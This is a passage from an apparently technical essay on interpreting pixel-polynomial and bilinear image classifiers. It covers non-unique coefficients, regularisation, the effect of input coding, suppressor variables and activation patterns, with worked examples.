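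Noise also increased the number of important patterns, according to the measurements in the paper's appendix, although the main text states the opposite. The same measurements show that noise concentrated each pattern on fewer pixels. Penalising large weights reduced the number of important patterns. Shifting the training images by up to seven pixels made the patterns smoother but did not remove the stray weights. It also produced copies of the same pattern in different places, again because positions are fixed.

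The best of these digit classifiers reached 98.1% accuracy, above the 2020 polynomial (95.94%) but below the small convolutional network it was compared with (99.03%). The evidence on clothing images is weaker. *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (Abohwo and Mosen, 2025) reports 97.8% on MNIST for a network with two bilinear layers, but only 84.6% on Fashion-MNIST. That is slightly above the 83.9% reached in the benchmark by Xiao and colleagues by a support vector classifier limited to weighted sums of single pixels. Abohwo and Mosen also trained a modified layer whose leading patterns had a similarity above 0.95 to those of a bilinear layer, but the modification adds a nonlinear function, so the sum of squared matches no longer gives the exact score.

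### Recovering a hidden rule

People can easily read too much into pictures of digits, so Pearce and colleagues also tried a task with a known answer. The researcher Stephen Casper had labelled MNIST images by a secret rule, trained a small convolutional network on the labels and challenged others to find the rule. An image was positive if it resembled either a particular image of a 1 or the negative of that image.

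In *Solving the mechanistic interpretability challenges*, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn (2023) describe how they found a formula that agreed with the network on 96.2% of images. They had the images and a picture of the target as a hint. They plotted the outputs of a 200-unit layer, generated an image that strongly activated each unit, and noticed that many of these images looked like a 1 or its negative. They arrived at the formula after some trial and error.

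Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear model on the same task and decomposed the difference between its two scores. One eigenvalue, 0.19, was much larger in magnitude than the rest; the next largest positive one was 0.02 and the most negative was −0.04. The corresponding pattern could be read without the images or the hint, and it resembled the target, with its positive area matching the 1 and its negative area matching the inverted 1.

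This was a favourable test. The method does not work on Casper's original network, so the researchers had to train a model of their own. The rule also suits a polynomial of degree 2 unusually well. In the formula found by Heimersheim and Hobbhahn, s is the image multiplied pixel by pixel by "target minus one half" and added up, and an image is negative if s lies between −17,305 and −7,762. That is the same as

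(s + 12,533.5)² < 4,771.5²,

which is a single squared match with a constant added. It also explains why this model, unlike the others, benefited greatly from having constants. The test shows that the decomposition finds a pattern when the rule consists of one, but a rule that needed many patterns would be a harder test.

### Misleading the classifier on purpose

The most direct evidence that the patterns affect behaviour comes from adversarial masks, which are faint pictures added to an image to make the model misclassify it. Pearce and colleagues built theirs from the weights alone, without running the model. Patterns for different digits overlap, so adding one pattern to an image would raise the scores of several digits. To avoid this, they took ten leading positive patterns and calculated a mask for each, whose dot product is 1 with that pattern and 0 with the other nine.

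Masks for the digit 3 lowered accuracy much more than the same masks with their pixels shuffled, and the model answered "3" more often, even though the researchers had trained it with noise. The masks did not look like a 3, so a person who knew the patterns only as pictures of strokes would not have guessed what would fool the model.

Even when the mask was placed only on pixels near the border that are lit in fewer than 1% of images, it misled a model trained without noise more than a shuffled mask did. This confirmed that the stray border weights, first noticed in the pictures, could change the model's answers on test images.

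## Testing whether the data determine the coefficients

A coefficient is a finding about digits or clothes only if the training images rule out other values for it. They may fail to do so even when the model fits every image perfectly. In the four-pixel task, take the two diagonals and the two rows as training images, with a target score of 1 for diagonals and 0 for rows. Both of these scores fit exactly:

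ad + bc and 1 − ab − cd.

Someone who reads the first would say that the model looks for diagonal pairs of bright pixels. Someone who reads the second would say that it looks for horizontal pairs and accepts everything else as a diagonal. On pictures outside the training set, the two models disagree:

| New picture | ad + bc | 1 − ab − cd |
|---|---|---|
| Left column, a and c on | 0 | 1 |
| Right column, b and d on | 0 | 1 |
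| All pixels off | 0 | 1 |
| All pixels on | 2 | −1 |

There are infinitely many other perfect fits. If the model may use a constant and these four products, every perfect fit has the form

t + (1 − t)·(ad + bc) − t·(ab + cd),

where t can be any number. The score of a column is t itself, so the training images tell us nothing about columns. The trouble comes from an exact relation between the terms. Each training picture switches on exactly one of the four products, so the products always add up to 1, which is also the value of the constant term.

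In every perfect fit, the coefficient of ad exceeds the coefficient of ab by (1 − t) − (−t) = 1. The data therefore show that a diagonal pair has a larger coefficient than a horizontal pair. They do not determine the sign of the coefficient of ad, which is positive when t is less than 1 and negative when t is greater than 1.

### How a solver picks one fit

*A Farewell to the Bias-Variance Tradeoff?* (2021) explains that a model with more terms than training examples always has infinitely many least-squares solutions. Fitting software usually returns only one of them. A common choice is the minimum-norm solution, which has the smallest sum of squared coefficients. In the four-pixel example, that sum is 5t² − 4t + 2, which is smallest at t = 0.4.

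*Minimum weight norm models do not always generalize well for over-parameterized problems* (2018) gives the general formula:

w = Xᵀ·(X·Xᵀ)⁻¹·y.

X is a table with one row per image and one column per term, y lists the target scores and w lists the coefficients. The formula gives each training image a weight, here 0.6 for each diagonal and −0.4 for each row. A term's coefficient is the sum, over all training images, of the term's value times the image's weight. A term that is zero in every training image therefore gets a coefficient of zero, and two terms whose values match in every training image get equal coefficients.

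Gradient descent reaches the same solution if all coefficients start at zero. From other starting points it can reach any of the perfect fits, as *Predictive Model Degrees of Freedom in Linear Regression* (2021) shows. For example, if it started at ad + bc, it would stay there because the error is already zero.

Small differences between rules change the result. Many programs leave the constant out of the sum they minimise, and some minimise absolute values instead of squares:

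| What the solver minimises | Constant | ad and bc | ab and cd | Score of a column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of squares | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| Sum of squares, without the constant | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sum of absolute values | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of absolute values, without the constant | any t from 0 to 1 | 1 − t | −t | t |

With a cutoff of one half, the first rule puts columns in the same class as rows, and the second leaves them on the boundary. The last rule does not produce a unique answer. The choice of rule also matters in larger problems, where it can greatly affect how well a model does on new data, according to *Minimum Norm Interpolation via The Local Theory of Banach Spaces* (2026).

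### The coefficients of the 2020 model

Emschwiller and colleagues fitted 18,740 coefficients per class to batches of 1,000 images. Each class's coefficients could therefore be changed in at least 17,740 independent ways without changing the score of any image in the batch. The solver must have used some rule to select one set of coefficients from those that gave the same scores, but the researchers do not name it in their description of the experiment.

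They then averaged the results of 50 batches. Emschwiller calls this "bagging-type" in his thesis, after the standard practice of averaging models fitted to random samples. If each batch fit was the minimum-norm one, the data may determine the average better than they determine the individual fits. Patil and Du (2023), in *Generalized equivalences between subsampling and ridge regularization*, prove that for large problems such an average behaves much like a single ridge regression on the full dataset. Ridge regression is least squares with a penalty on the sum of squared coefficients. Smaller batches correspond to a heavier penalty.

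Their proof assumes that every combination of inputs varies, which is false for images whose borders are always black, so it is only a rough guide here. It still suggests that the batch size affected the coefficients. Because random batches overlap, the 50 batches would have contained only about 34,000 different images.

The 50 batches also produced 50 lists of coefficients for each class, which could have been compared. The paper plots the accuracy of each batch and of the growing average, but does not report how much any coefficient varied from batch to batch.

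One of their theorems gives a rough idea of how much data would be enough to determine the coefficients. It covers networks whose units apply a polynomial, such as squaring, and assumes noise-free labels and inputs that vary continuously. If the number of examples is at least the number of possible monomials, any such network that fits all the examples must equal the network that produced the labels. For one layer of squaring units on 784 pixels, this condition requires 308,505 examples, about five times the size of the MNIST training set. The small window reduces the number of terms enough that 60,000 images could in principle determine most of the coefficients, but a batch of 1,000 could not.

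### What the number 18,740 suggests

The number of features suggests a second, simpler source of ambiguity. In a row of 28 pixels, each pixel can share a three-pixel window with itself and with up to two pixels on either side. That would make 28·5 = 140 combinations, but 6 of them fall off the ends, which leaves 134. The same count applies vertically, so the whole image has 134² = 17,956 combinations, and

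784 + 134² = 18,740.

This count seems to include each pixel paired with itself, which gives the 784 squares, and to treat x3·x4 and x4·x3 as different. The program probably went through every pixel and all its neighbours, and so entered each of the 8,586 products of two different pixels twice. This is inferred from the total, and the paper does not confirm it. The paper's formula for the full set of products leaves out squares, and the list would also have 18,740 entries if it had no squares and every term, including the single pixels, appeared twice. In both cases, the products of different pixels appear twice.

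If so, the data determine only the sum of the two coefficients. Values of 3 and 5 give the same scores as 8 and 0, or 108 and −100. The minimum-norm rule would choose 4 and 4, so a reader who looked up only one coefficient would see half the effect. Anyone with the coefficients could recover the full effect by adding each pair.

The duplication may also have affected the fit. Splitting a coefficient of 8 into two 4s lowers the sum of squares from 64 to 32. If the fitting rule favoured small squares, the duplicates would therefore have made the classifier rely more on products relative to single pixels.

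Pearce and colleagues deal with the same redundancy in their bilinear layers. The weights produce separate entries for "pixel 3 times pixel 4" and "pixel 4 times pixel 3", but only the sum of the two entries affects the score. Before computing any patterns, Pearce and colleagues replace both entries with their average.

Merging the duplicates and keeping the squares would still leave the 2020 model with 10,154 terms, ten times the number of images in a batch.

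### Terms that are almost the same

More images help determine the coefficients only if the terms vary separately across them. If a pixel at the border is black in every training image, its coefficient can have any value, and so can the coefficients of all products that contain it. With a 3 by 3 window, one such corner pixel leaves ten coefficients undetermined: those of the pixel itself, its square and its products with the other eight pixels.

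Neighbouring pixels cause a milder form of the problem. If two neighbours, a and b, had the same brightness in every training image, the scores a, b and 5a − 4b would be indistinguishable. In real images neighbours occasionally differ, so there may be a single best fit, but it depends heavily on the few images in which they differ.

The variance inflation factor measures how much this matters for a given coefficient. It equals

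1 / (1 − R²),

where R² is the share of a term's variation that a weighted sum of the other terms can reproduce. The factor is 1 if the other terms reproduce none of it, and infinite if they reproduce all of it. It says how much larger the variance of the estimated coefficient is than it would be if the term were uncorrelated with the others. The standard error grows by the square root of the factor.

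Suppose a model contains two neighbouring pixels, and the coefficient of one would be 0.5 with a standard error of 0.1 if they were uncorrelated:

| Correlation between the pixels | Variance inflation factor | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 0.90 | 5.3 | 0.23 |
| 0.95 | 10.3 | 0.32 |
| 0.99 | 50.3 | 0.71 |

In the last row even the sign of the coefficient is uncertain. Cheng and colleagues note that people often treat a factor above 10 as a cause for concern, although there is no firm rule.

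A pixel and its square can be harder to separate than two neighbouring pixels. Suppose a pixel is half grey in 5% of the images, and black or white equally often in the rest. Its square differs from it only in the half-grey images, so the variance inflation factor is 81 and the standard errors are nine times as large as they would be if the two terms were uncorrelated. The data still determine the sum of the two coefficients well, and this sum is the effect of turning the pixel from black to white. If the pixel is never grey, the two terms are identical, so the software by Cheng and colleagues does not compute powers of on-or-off inputs.

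Emschwiller and colleagues prove that the best coefficients are unique if the pixels vary independently, the data are unlimited and no product is listed twice. They also bound the condition number, which compares how well the data determine the best-determined and worst-determined combinations of coefficients. For degree 2 and 784 pixels, their simplified bound is a constant times 784⁶ (about 2 × 10^17). A bound this large guarantees little about the precision of the estimated coefficients, even before accounting for correlations between neighbouring pixels.

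Networks have the same problem inside their layers. Cheng and colleagues trained a network without convolutions on MNIST, with 64 units in each hidden layer, and calculated the factor for every unit's output. The factor was above 10 for one unit in the first layer and 62 in the second. It averaged about 3 × 10^13 for the ten final outputs, perhaps because these were probabilities that add up to 1, in which case each could be calculated exactly from the other nine.

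### Penalties and what they cost

Ridge regression produces a single solution for any penalty greater than zero. If we add the sum of squared coefficients to the sum of squared errors in the four-pixel task, the result is

⅓ + ⅓·(ad + bc) − ⅙·(ab + cd).

As the penalty shrinks towards zero, the ridge solution approaches the minimum-norm solution, as *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (2022) also describes. The data and the fitting criterion then allow only one value for each coefficient, so each is formally identified. But the score of a column, now ⅓, still depends entirely on the penalty, because no training picture provides evidence about it.

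Ridge also divides an effect among similar terms. If five neighbouring pixels always had the same brightness, each would get a fifth of their combined coefficient. A strong effect spread over a smooth area could then look weaker on a map of coefficients than a modest effect at an isolated pixel.

The lasso, which sets many coefficients to zero, instead tends to keep one of the five. Which one it keeps can change with the training sample. According to *Cluster Stability Selection* (2022), if q inputs are equally good stand-ins for the same underlying quantity, each tends to appear in only 1/q of the fits. *A Stable Lasso* (2025) points out that the lasso can also keep an irrelevant input that is strongly correlated with relevant ones.

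Brain-imaging researchers face this problem when they fit a weight to each voxel, the three-dimensional counterpart of a pixel, to produce maps much like those from a pixel polynomial. Neighbouring voxels are strongly correlated, and *Randomized Structural Sparsity based Support Identification* (2015) reports that the plain lasso often produces solutions that are too sparse and hard to interpret. *Small-sample Brain Mapping* (2012) groups neighbouring voxels into connected clusters and repeats the fit with randomisation. On two public datasets, this removed some uninformative regions, and the selected voxels gave better predictions than other methods did. The true set of relevant voxels was unknown, so better prediction was only indirect evidence that the map was right. Grouping also makes the terms less specific, because each coefficient then belongs to an area instead of a pixel.

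Orthogonal polynomials replace the terms with uncorrelated ones. For the pixel that is seldom grey, we can replace x squared with (x − ½)². This lowers the variance inflation factor from 81 to 1, and the coefficient of x becomes the effect of going from black to white, which the data determine well. But the squared term keeps the same coefficient and standard error. Its coefficient is still imprecise because the new term hardly varies, so a low factor does not prove that the data determine a coefficient precisely.

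Making different pixels uncorrelated requires more mixing. One method goes through the terms in order and subtracts from each the part that earlier terms can predict. The new terms depend on the order, and a late one may contain hundreds of pixels. *Stability Selection via Variable Decorrelation* (2025) shows that the lasso selects inputs more consistently when they are decorrelated first, but a reader would have to translate the selected inputs back into pixels.

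### Refitting on different images

Refitting a model on different samples shows how much a coefficient depends on the training sample. *Stability Selection* (Meinshausen and Bühlmann, 2008) describes a general method based on this idea. The method runs the lasso or another selection method on many random subsamples and keeps the inputs selected in more than a chosen share of the runs. Under certain assumptions, this limits the number of false selections.

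Stability selection can miss important inputs when they are correlated. *Stability Selection via Variable Decorrelation* restates a theorem by Faletto and Bien about a model with two highly correlated, equally important inputs and a third, less important one. As the sample grows, the lasso selects each of the important inputs in about half of the runs and the third in nearly all of them. A threshold of 60% would therefore keep only the least important input. In a pixel polynomial, stability selection could similarly drop two neighbouring products on the same stroke of a digit.

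Counting how often any member of a group appears can help, but the groups may be wrong. *Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors* (2025) instead measures whether a set of inputs spans nearly the same space of weighted sums as the sets selected in other runs. An input then counts as stable if other runs often select good substitutes for it. For a pixel polynomial, this would support a claim such as "the model uses brightness along this edge" without singling out one product. The similarity that Pearce and colleagues found between retrained models is also in patterns, not individual products.

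The most detailed test of individual weights comes from brain imaging. *Relationship between prediction accuracy and feature importance reliability* (Chen, Ooi and colleagues, 2023) used scans of 5,260 children to predict 36 measures of cognition, personality and mental health. Each input was the correlation between activity in two brain regions, so it involved a pair of locations, as a pixel product does. The 419 regions gave 87,571 inputs. The researchers combined the scanning sites into ten groups, divided these into halves in all 126 possible ways, fitted models to each half and compared the two sets of weights.

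The regression weights were unreliable even with about 2,600 children in each half. The covariance between each input and the model's prediction was more reliable, averaging 0.75 for cognition, 0.57 for personality and 0.53 for mental health on a scale where 1 means the two halves gave identical lists. An earlier study by Tian and Zalesky, which Chen and colleagues set out to re-examine, had at most 400 participants and found poor reliability for both quantities. In that study, dividing the brain into more regions improved the predictions but made the weights less reliable. Higher-resolution images could have a similar effect on a pixel polynomial, since closer pixels are usually more alike.

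Klosin and Vives-i-Bastida (2022) directly report how stable a coefficient is in a degree-2 polynomial in *Bagged Polynomial Regression*. Their model identifies crops from 174 satellite measurements by averaging 80 ridge-penalised polynomials, each fitted to 50 randomly chosen measurements. They collected the single-input coefficient of one greenness measure from every polynomial that included that measure. The mean coefficient in the soybean score was −0.121, with a standard error of 0.051. The negative sign matches the expectation that soybeans are less green than other crops in early July.

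About 23 of the 80 polynomials should have included the greenness measure. If the researchers calculated the standard error in the usual way, dividing the standard deviation by the square root of that number, the individual coefficients had a standard deviation of about 0.24. That is twice the size of their mean, so many of them were probably positive. Fitting more polynomials to the same data would shrink the standard error without adding any evidence. The coefficient also changes meaning from one polynomial to the next, because it includes the effects of any correlated measurements that polynomial omits.

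A coefficient's stability across samples does not show that the data, rather than the solver, determined its value. For example, the coefficient of a pixel that is always black will be exactly zero in every minimum-norm refit. Chen and colleagues prove a related result, that reliable weights are necessary for accurate ones but do not guarantee them. One can check whether the data determine a coefficient by refitting the same images with a different penalty, or by running gradient descent without a penalty from several random starting points. Under gradient descent, the always-black pixel's coefficient stays at its starting value, while a coefficient that the images determine reaches the same value from every start if training runs long enough.

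## Testing what a coefficient says about the image

A coefficient can mislead a reader even when the training images allow only one value for it. The value depends on which brightness counts as zero, and it can be large for a pixel that is unrelated to the class.

### Which brightness counts as zero

As the earlier example of a negative showed, storing the four-pixel pictures with 1 for black and 0 for white turns ad + bc into

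2 − a − b − c − d + ad + bc.

All four single-pixel coefficients have changed from 0 to −1, although no prediction has changed. A reader would conclude from the first formula that single pixels have no effect of their own, and from the second that every black pixel is evidence against a diagonal.

The formulas can give a pixel different coefficients because, in a model without squares, a single-pixel coefficient describes only what happens when that pixel goes from 0 to 1 while all the others stay at 0. In the first formula, the others are black, so lighting one pixel completes no diagonal. In the second, they are white, so blackening one pixel breaks one of the two diagonals and lowers the score from 2 to 1. On MNIST, where 0 is the black background, the coefficient gives the effect of lighting one pixel in an empty image, which the classifier will never have to label.

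Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, give the general rule for two inputs. For any numbers α and β,

p + q·a + r·d + w·ad = (p − w·α·β) + (q + w·β)·a + (r + w·α)·d + w·(a − α)·(d − β).

If we measure pixel d from β instead of 0, the coefficient of a changes from q to q + w·β, while the product keeps its coefficient w. In a longer polynomial, every product that contains a adds a similar amount to a's coefficient. A polynomial with all pairs of 784 pixels has 783 products that contain a, so moving the zero can easily reverse the sign of a single-pixel coefficient.

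Changing the pixel scale from 0–1 to 0–255 divides single-pixel coefficients by 255 and the coefficients of two-pixel products by 65,025, so a list of the largest coefficients can look quite different on the two scales.

The coding also changes how important the products seem as a group. Without its two products, the first formula gives every picture a score of 0, while the second, also without its products, gives the number of bright pixels minus 2.

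### Measuring from the average

A less arbitrary choice is to measure each pixel from its average value. If every pixel is on in half of the pictures, we can write A for a − ½, B for b − ½ and so on, and ad + bc becomes

½ + ½·(A + B + C + D) + AD + BC.

In the negative, the single-pixel coefficients are −½, the same size as in the original image but with the opposite sign, as expected, because the values now measure darkness. The coefficient also has a more useful meaning than before, because its size, ½, is the average amount that lighting pixel a raises the score, which is 1 if d is on and 0 if d is off.

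Lengerich and colleagues recommend a more general method, the functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) decomposition. It splits the score into a constant, a function of each pixel, a function of each pair of pixels, and so on. If we fix all but one of a function's pixels at any values, the function must average zero over the images. The pair functions then contain only "pure" interactions, the part of the score that functions of fewer pixels can't explain.

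To find the pure interaction of a pair, Lengerich and colleagues write the pair's contribution as a table with a row for each value of one pixel and a column for each value of the other. They subtract the average of each row and add it to the function of the row's pixel, do the same with the columns, and repeat until every average is zero. If all four combinations of a and d are equally common, the results for "a and d" (which is ad) and "a or d" (which is a + d − ad) are:

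| Pixels | a and d | Pure interaction | a or d | Pure interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both off | 0 | ¼ | 0 | −¼ |
| One on | 0 | −¼ | 1 | ¼ |
| Both on | 1 | ¼ | 1 | −¼ |

The pure interaction between two pixels depends only on whether they match. "And" and "or" both contain this interaction, with opposite signs, and otherwise consist of a constant and single-pixel effects. A product's coefficient alone therefore does not show whether the model detects two bright pixels together.

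The decomposition is uniquely defined only for a chosen distribution of images. When the pixels vary independently, the effect of pixel a in ad + bc equals the average of d, which is 0.5 if d is on in half of the images and 0.2 if d is on in a fifth of them. If the only images are the two diagonals and the two rows, single pixels explain none of the differences in score. Lengerich and colleagues conclude that effects are meaningful only together with a data distribution, and that the right one is the true distribution, which has to be estimated from limited data. When they applied the method to additive models of several real datasets, some of the resulting effects contradicted those in the original models.

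Subtracting each pixel's average does not make a product a pure interaction when the pixels are correlated, as neighbouring pixels are. Suppose two pixels always match and are on in a fifth of the images. After centring, their product is 0.8 · 0.8 = 0.64 when they are on and 0.04 when they are off, so a single-pixel term could replace it. *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects* (2020) states that a product is a pure interaction only if its two inputs have mean zero and are uncorrelated.

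In *Interpretable Neural Networks based classifiers for categorical inputs*, Zamuner and De Los Rios (2021) used a similar rule to read a small network they had trained on MNIST images with four brightness levels. They gave each pixel one on-or-off input per level, which let them rewrite the network exactly as a polynomial. Their rule made the coefficients average zero over each pixel's levels. Images of the single-pixel effects resembled digits. For the digit 0, the most important pairs of distant pixels had one pixel in the ring and one in the hole inside it. The whole network classified 91.4% of the test images correctly, compared with 90.8% for the terms up to pairs and 72.5% for the single-pixel terms alone. The rule moves as much as possible from the products into the single-pixel terms, so the 72.5% depends on the rule as well as on the network.

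### Pixels that cancel noise

In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) warned brain researchers about a problem that no choice of zero can fix. In their simplest example, one measurement contains the signal of interest plus a disturbance, such as the heartbeat, and a second contains only the disturbance. The best classifier subtracts the second from the first, so it gives both equally large weights.

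The same can happen with pixels. Suppose pixel x1 lies on the garment and is 0.2 brighter for coats than for shirts, while x2 lies in the background. The lighting varies between photographs and adds the same amount to both pixels.

| Garment | Lighting | x1 | x2 | x1 − x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coat | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Coat | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Coat | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Shirt | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
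| Shirt | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Shirt | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |

The score x1 − x2 with a cutoff of 0.1 classifies all six images correctly. A cutoff on x1 alone gets at most four right, and a cutoff on x2 alone gets three, which is no better than chance. Pixel x2 is a suppressor, meaning that it doesn't predict the garment by itself but improves the prediction by cancelling noise in x1. A reader who saw its coefficient of −1 might wrongly conclude that coats tend to have darker backgrounds than shirts.

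A suppressor can have the largest weight. In another example by Haufe and colleagues, the first input averages 1.5 in one class and −1.5 in the other, while the second averages 0 in both. Within each class, the inputs have variances of 1.02 and 0.15 and a covariance of −0.30. The best linear classifier then gives the second input twice the weight of the first. The classifier's score correlates with the class at 0.92, compared with 0.83 for the first input alone and 0.04 for the second. The second input's true correlation is 0, so the 0.04 is due to chance.

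Refitting on new samples does not reveal a suppressor, because its weight is useful in every fit. In a simulation with 100 datasets, Haufe and colleagues found large, very stable weights in an area that contained no signal. Penalising large weights did not remove them. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) reports that decorrelating the inputs first does not always help either.

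### Turning weights into activation patterns

Haufe and colleagues propose a correction for linear models. In place of an input's weight, they report the covariance between that input and the model's score, and they call the resulting list an activation pattern. For a single score the formula is

pattern = Σ·w,

where w lists the weights and Σ is the table of covariances between the inputs. In the six photographs, x1 has a covariance of 0.01 with the score and x2 has a covariance of 0. In the second example, the variance of the first input over both classes together is 1.02 + 1.5² = 3.27, so weights of 1 and 2 give

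3.27·1 − 0.30·2 = 2.67 and −0.30·1 + 0.15·2 = 0.

The suppressor disappears in both cases. In the simulation, the unpenalised weights correlated at only 0.44 with the true signal map. A lasso penalty raised the correlation to 0.65 and a ridge penalty to 0.76, while all the activation patterns reached at least 0.96.

In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2022) ran a larger comparison on artificial 8-by-8 images. The class signal was in the upper left and lower left corners, and a strong disturbance in the upper left and upper right. They created 100 datasets of 1,000 images for each of five signal strengths and trained classifiers that were weighted sums of single pixels, the simplest kind of pixel polynomial. At the highest signal strength, these classifiers were almost perfectly accurate but had large weights in the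 upper right corner, where nothing depended on the class. Activation patterns showed both signal areas and correctly left the right half of the image blank.

A common alternative is to shuffle one pixel's values among the images and measure how much accuracy falls. In this test, shuffling made the upper right corner look more important than the lower left, which contained only signal. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) derives the same weakness mathematically for two inputs. Shuffling x2 in the six photographs ruins the classifier, which correctly shows that the model needs x2 but is no evidence that x2 differs between coats and shirts.

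*XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023), a follow-up with nonlinear tasks, uses images of T-shaped and L-shaped figures on noisy backgrounds of 64 by 64 pixels. One task resembles the diagonals and rows task but has larger images. Every image contains both figures. In one class, both are brighter than the background or both are darker, and in the other class, one is brighter and one is darker. No single pixel can therefore identify the class, but the product of a T pixel and an L pixel can.

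Clark and colleagues tested sixteen ways of marking important pixels, mostly on neural networks and never on a polynomial. Smoothing the background noise, which turns nearby background pixels into suppressors, worsened most results. With smooth backgrounds, a simple edge detector that didn't use the classifier beat nearly all the methods on two of the four tasks. Two network versions of activation patterns did best on the task with both figures, but poorly when the figures could move and rotate. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) tests a newer extension on the same images.

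It is hard to say how often suppressors cause problems outside such tests. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, objected that Haufe and colleagues had chosen cases with weak signals. They took recordings from 38 electrodes in one resting patient, added artificial signals of varying strength to some of them, and ranked the electrodes by weight. Electrodes without an added signal seldom reached the top ten, and even less often when the signal was strong or widespread. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda conclude that weights can sometimes be trusted, but that it is difficult to know whether they can be trusted for a given problem.

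### Limits of the correction for pixel products

The method of Haufe and colleagues allows inputs calculated from other measurements, so it also applies to pixel products. But the result again depends on which pixel value counts as zero. Suppose pixel a differs between the classes and pixel d varies independently of everything else. The product ad still varies with the class because it contains a, and so do most other products that contain a. Subtracting each pixel's average before multiplying makes the covariance between ad and the class zero in this case.

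The pattern may also reveal nothing specific to the model. Haufe and colleagues prove that, for an ordinary least-squares fit, the pattern is proportional to the covariance between each input and the class. Anyone could calculate this covariance from the labelled images without training a classifier.

Two different models can have the same activation patterns, as the four-pixel task shows. The models ad + bc and 1 − ab − cd give the same scores on the two diagonals and the two rows (see the discussion of non-unique coefficients), so their activation patterns on those pictures are identical. Both have ⅛ for ad and bc, and −⅛ for ab and cd. But on columns, ad + bc scores 0 and 1 − ab − cd scores 1. The pattern correctly describes how the training pictures differ, but we can't use it to determine which of the two models we have.

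### When one pixel changes

People often want to know how the answer would change if a particular pixel were brighter. For a weighted sum of single pixels, the coefficient gives the answer. In a polynomial with products, the answer depends on the rest of the image. In the four-term model ad + bc − ab − cd, collecting the terms that contain a gives

a·(d − b),

so turning pixel a on raises the score by 1 if d is on and b is off, lowers it by 1 if b is on and d is off, and otherwise has no effect. Over all sixteen pictures the average effect is zero, and a centred single-pixel coefficient would therefore make a look irrelevant. In the 2020 polynomial, the effect of most pixels depends on the brightness of 24 neighbours.

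The effect of changing one pixel in a given image is easy to calculate exactly, but the changed image may not be realistic. In the six photographs, raising x2 by 0.3 and leaving x1 alone lowers the score by 0.3, which is enough to change the classification of any coat to shirt. Brighter lighting that raised both pixels by 0.3 would not change the score. Wilming and colleagues argue that changing correlated inputs one at a time gives limited insight into how a model behaves in normal use, because the resulting combinations do not follow the distribution of the training data. But an engineer worried about a dead pixel in the camera needs to calculate the effect of changing that pixel alone.

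### Describing the model or describing the data

In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should define what makes an explanation correct before they design methods to produce one. For many uses, they propose that a method should, at a minimum, mark an input as important only if it is statistically associated with the target. Coefficients fail this test whenever there is a suppressor. Haufe and colleagues therefore reject the idea that linear and additive models are interpretable just because they are simple, and argue that nobody can interpret their weights unambiguously without knowing how the data arose.

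A defender of pixel polynomials can reply that a suppressor's coefficient correctly describes the model, which does subtract x2. Anyone who wants to calculate the model's output, find an input that fools it or correct a fault in it needs to know that. Wilming and colleagues concede that knowing which inputs influence a model can help with debugging.

The two sides are answering different questions, since a coefficient shows what the model does with a pixel and an association shows whether coats and shirts differ there. Haufe and colleagues themselves say in their 2026 paper that users need different information. A developer may want to drop unused inputs, a doctor may want to know whether a model relies on something with no biological relevance, and a regulator may ask whether sex or race unduly affects hiring decisions. A large weight on sex would not answer the regulator's question, because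 the model could be using sex to remove differences between the sexes from another input.

Confusing the two questions can lead researchers to misread a model's weights. In *Interpreting weights of multimodal machine learning models*, Winter, Goltermann and colleagues (2021) criticise a study in which researchers trained a classifier to recognise adults who had been maltreated as children. The inputs included brain measurements, age, social status and psychiatric symptoms, and the researchers took large weights on brain regions as signs of altered brain structure. Winter and colleagues point out that a region could have a large weight without any link to maltreatment, and that the other inputs probably accounted for most of the accuracy. They recommend training a model on the brain measurements alone.

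The proposed requirement has a weakness when researchers apply it to one pixel at a time. In the diagonals and rows, no single pixel is associated with the class, so none would count as important, although the class depends only on the pixels. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, accept that looking at inputs one at a time is not enough. Their example also shows how easily the coding of inputs causes mistakes. They say that if two independent inputs are 0 or 1 with equal probability, neither input alone is informative about their product. But the product is 1 half of the time when the first input is 1, and never when it is 0. The claim is true if the inputs are −1 or 1.

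Martin and Haufe think causal knowledge is necessary. In their example, a blood glucose reading is 85, plus 0.4 for every gram of carbohydrate eaten at breakfast, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise. A reading of 125 suggests diabetes in someone who has not eaten, but 100 grams of carbohydrate would explain it equally well. A large breakfast is therefore evidence against diabetes once the reading is known, although it does not protect anyone from the disease. They modify a standard importance measure to calculate what would happen if someone set the other inputs by intervention, which gives breakfast no importance. The calculation requires a diagram of what causes what. Drawing one for a known disturbance such as lighting seems feasible, but drawing one for 784 pixels would be very difficult.

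Simpler tests can still narrow down what a surprising coefficient means. If a background pixel has a large coefficient, the model's builder can train a second classifier on that pixel alone. If this classifier beats chance, the background differs between the classes, and the model may be using it as a shortcut. Accuracy at chance suggests a suppressor or a pure interaction. The builder can also remove the suspicious feature from the test images and check whether accuracy falls. *Feature salience* (2026) reports that models trained on images with a watermark equally common in every class did equally well on images without one, so a mark that appears important in an explanation is not necessarily a shortcut.

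## What is hidden in a convolutional network and what can be recovered

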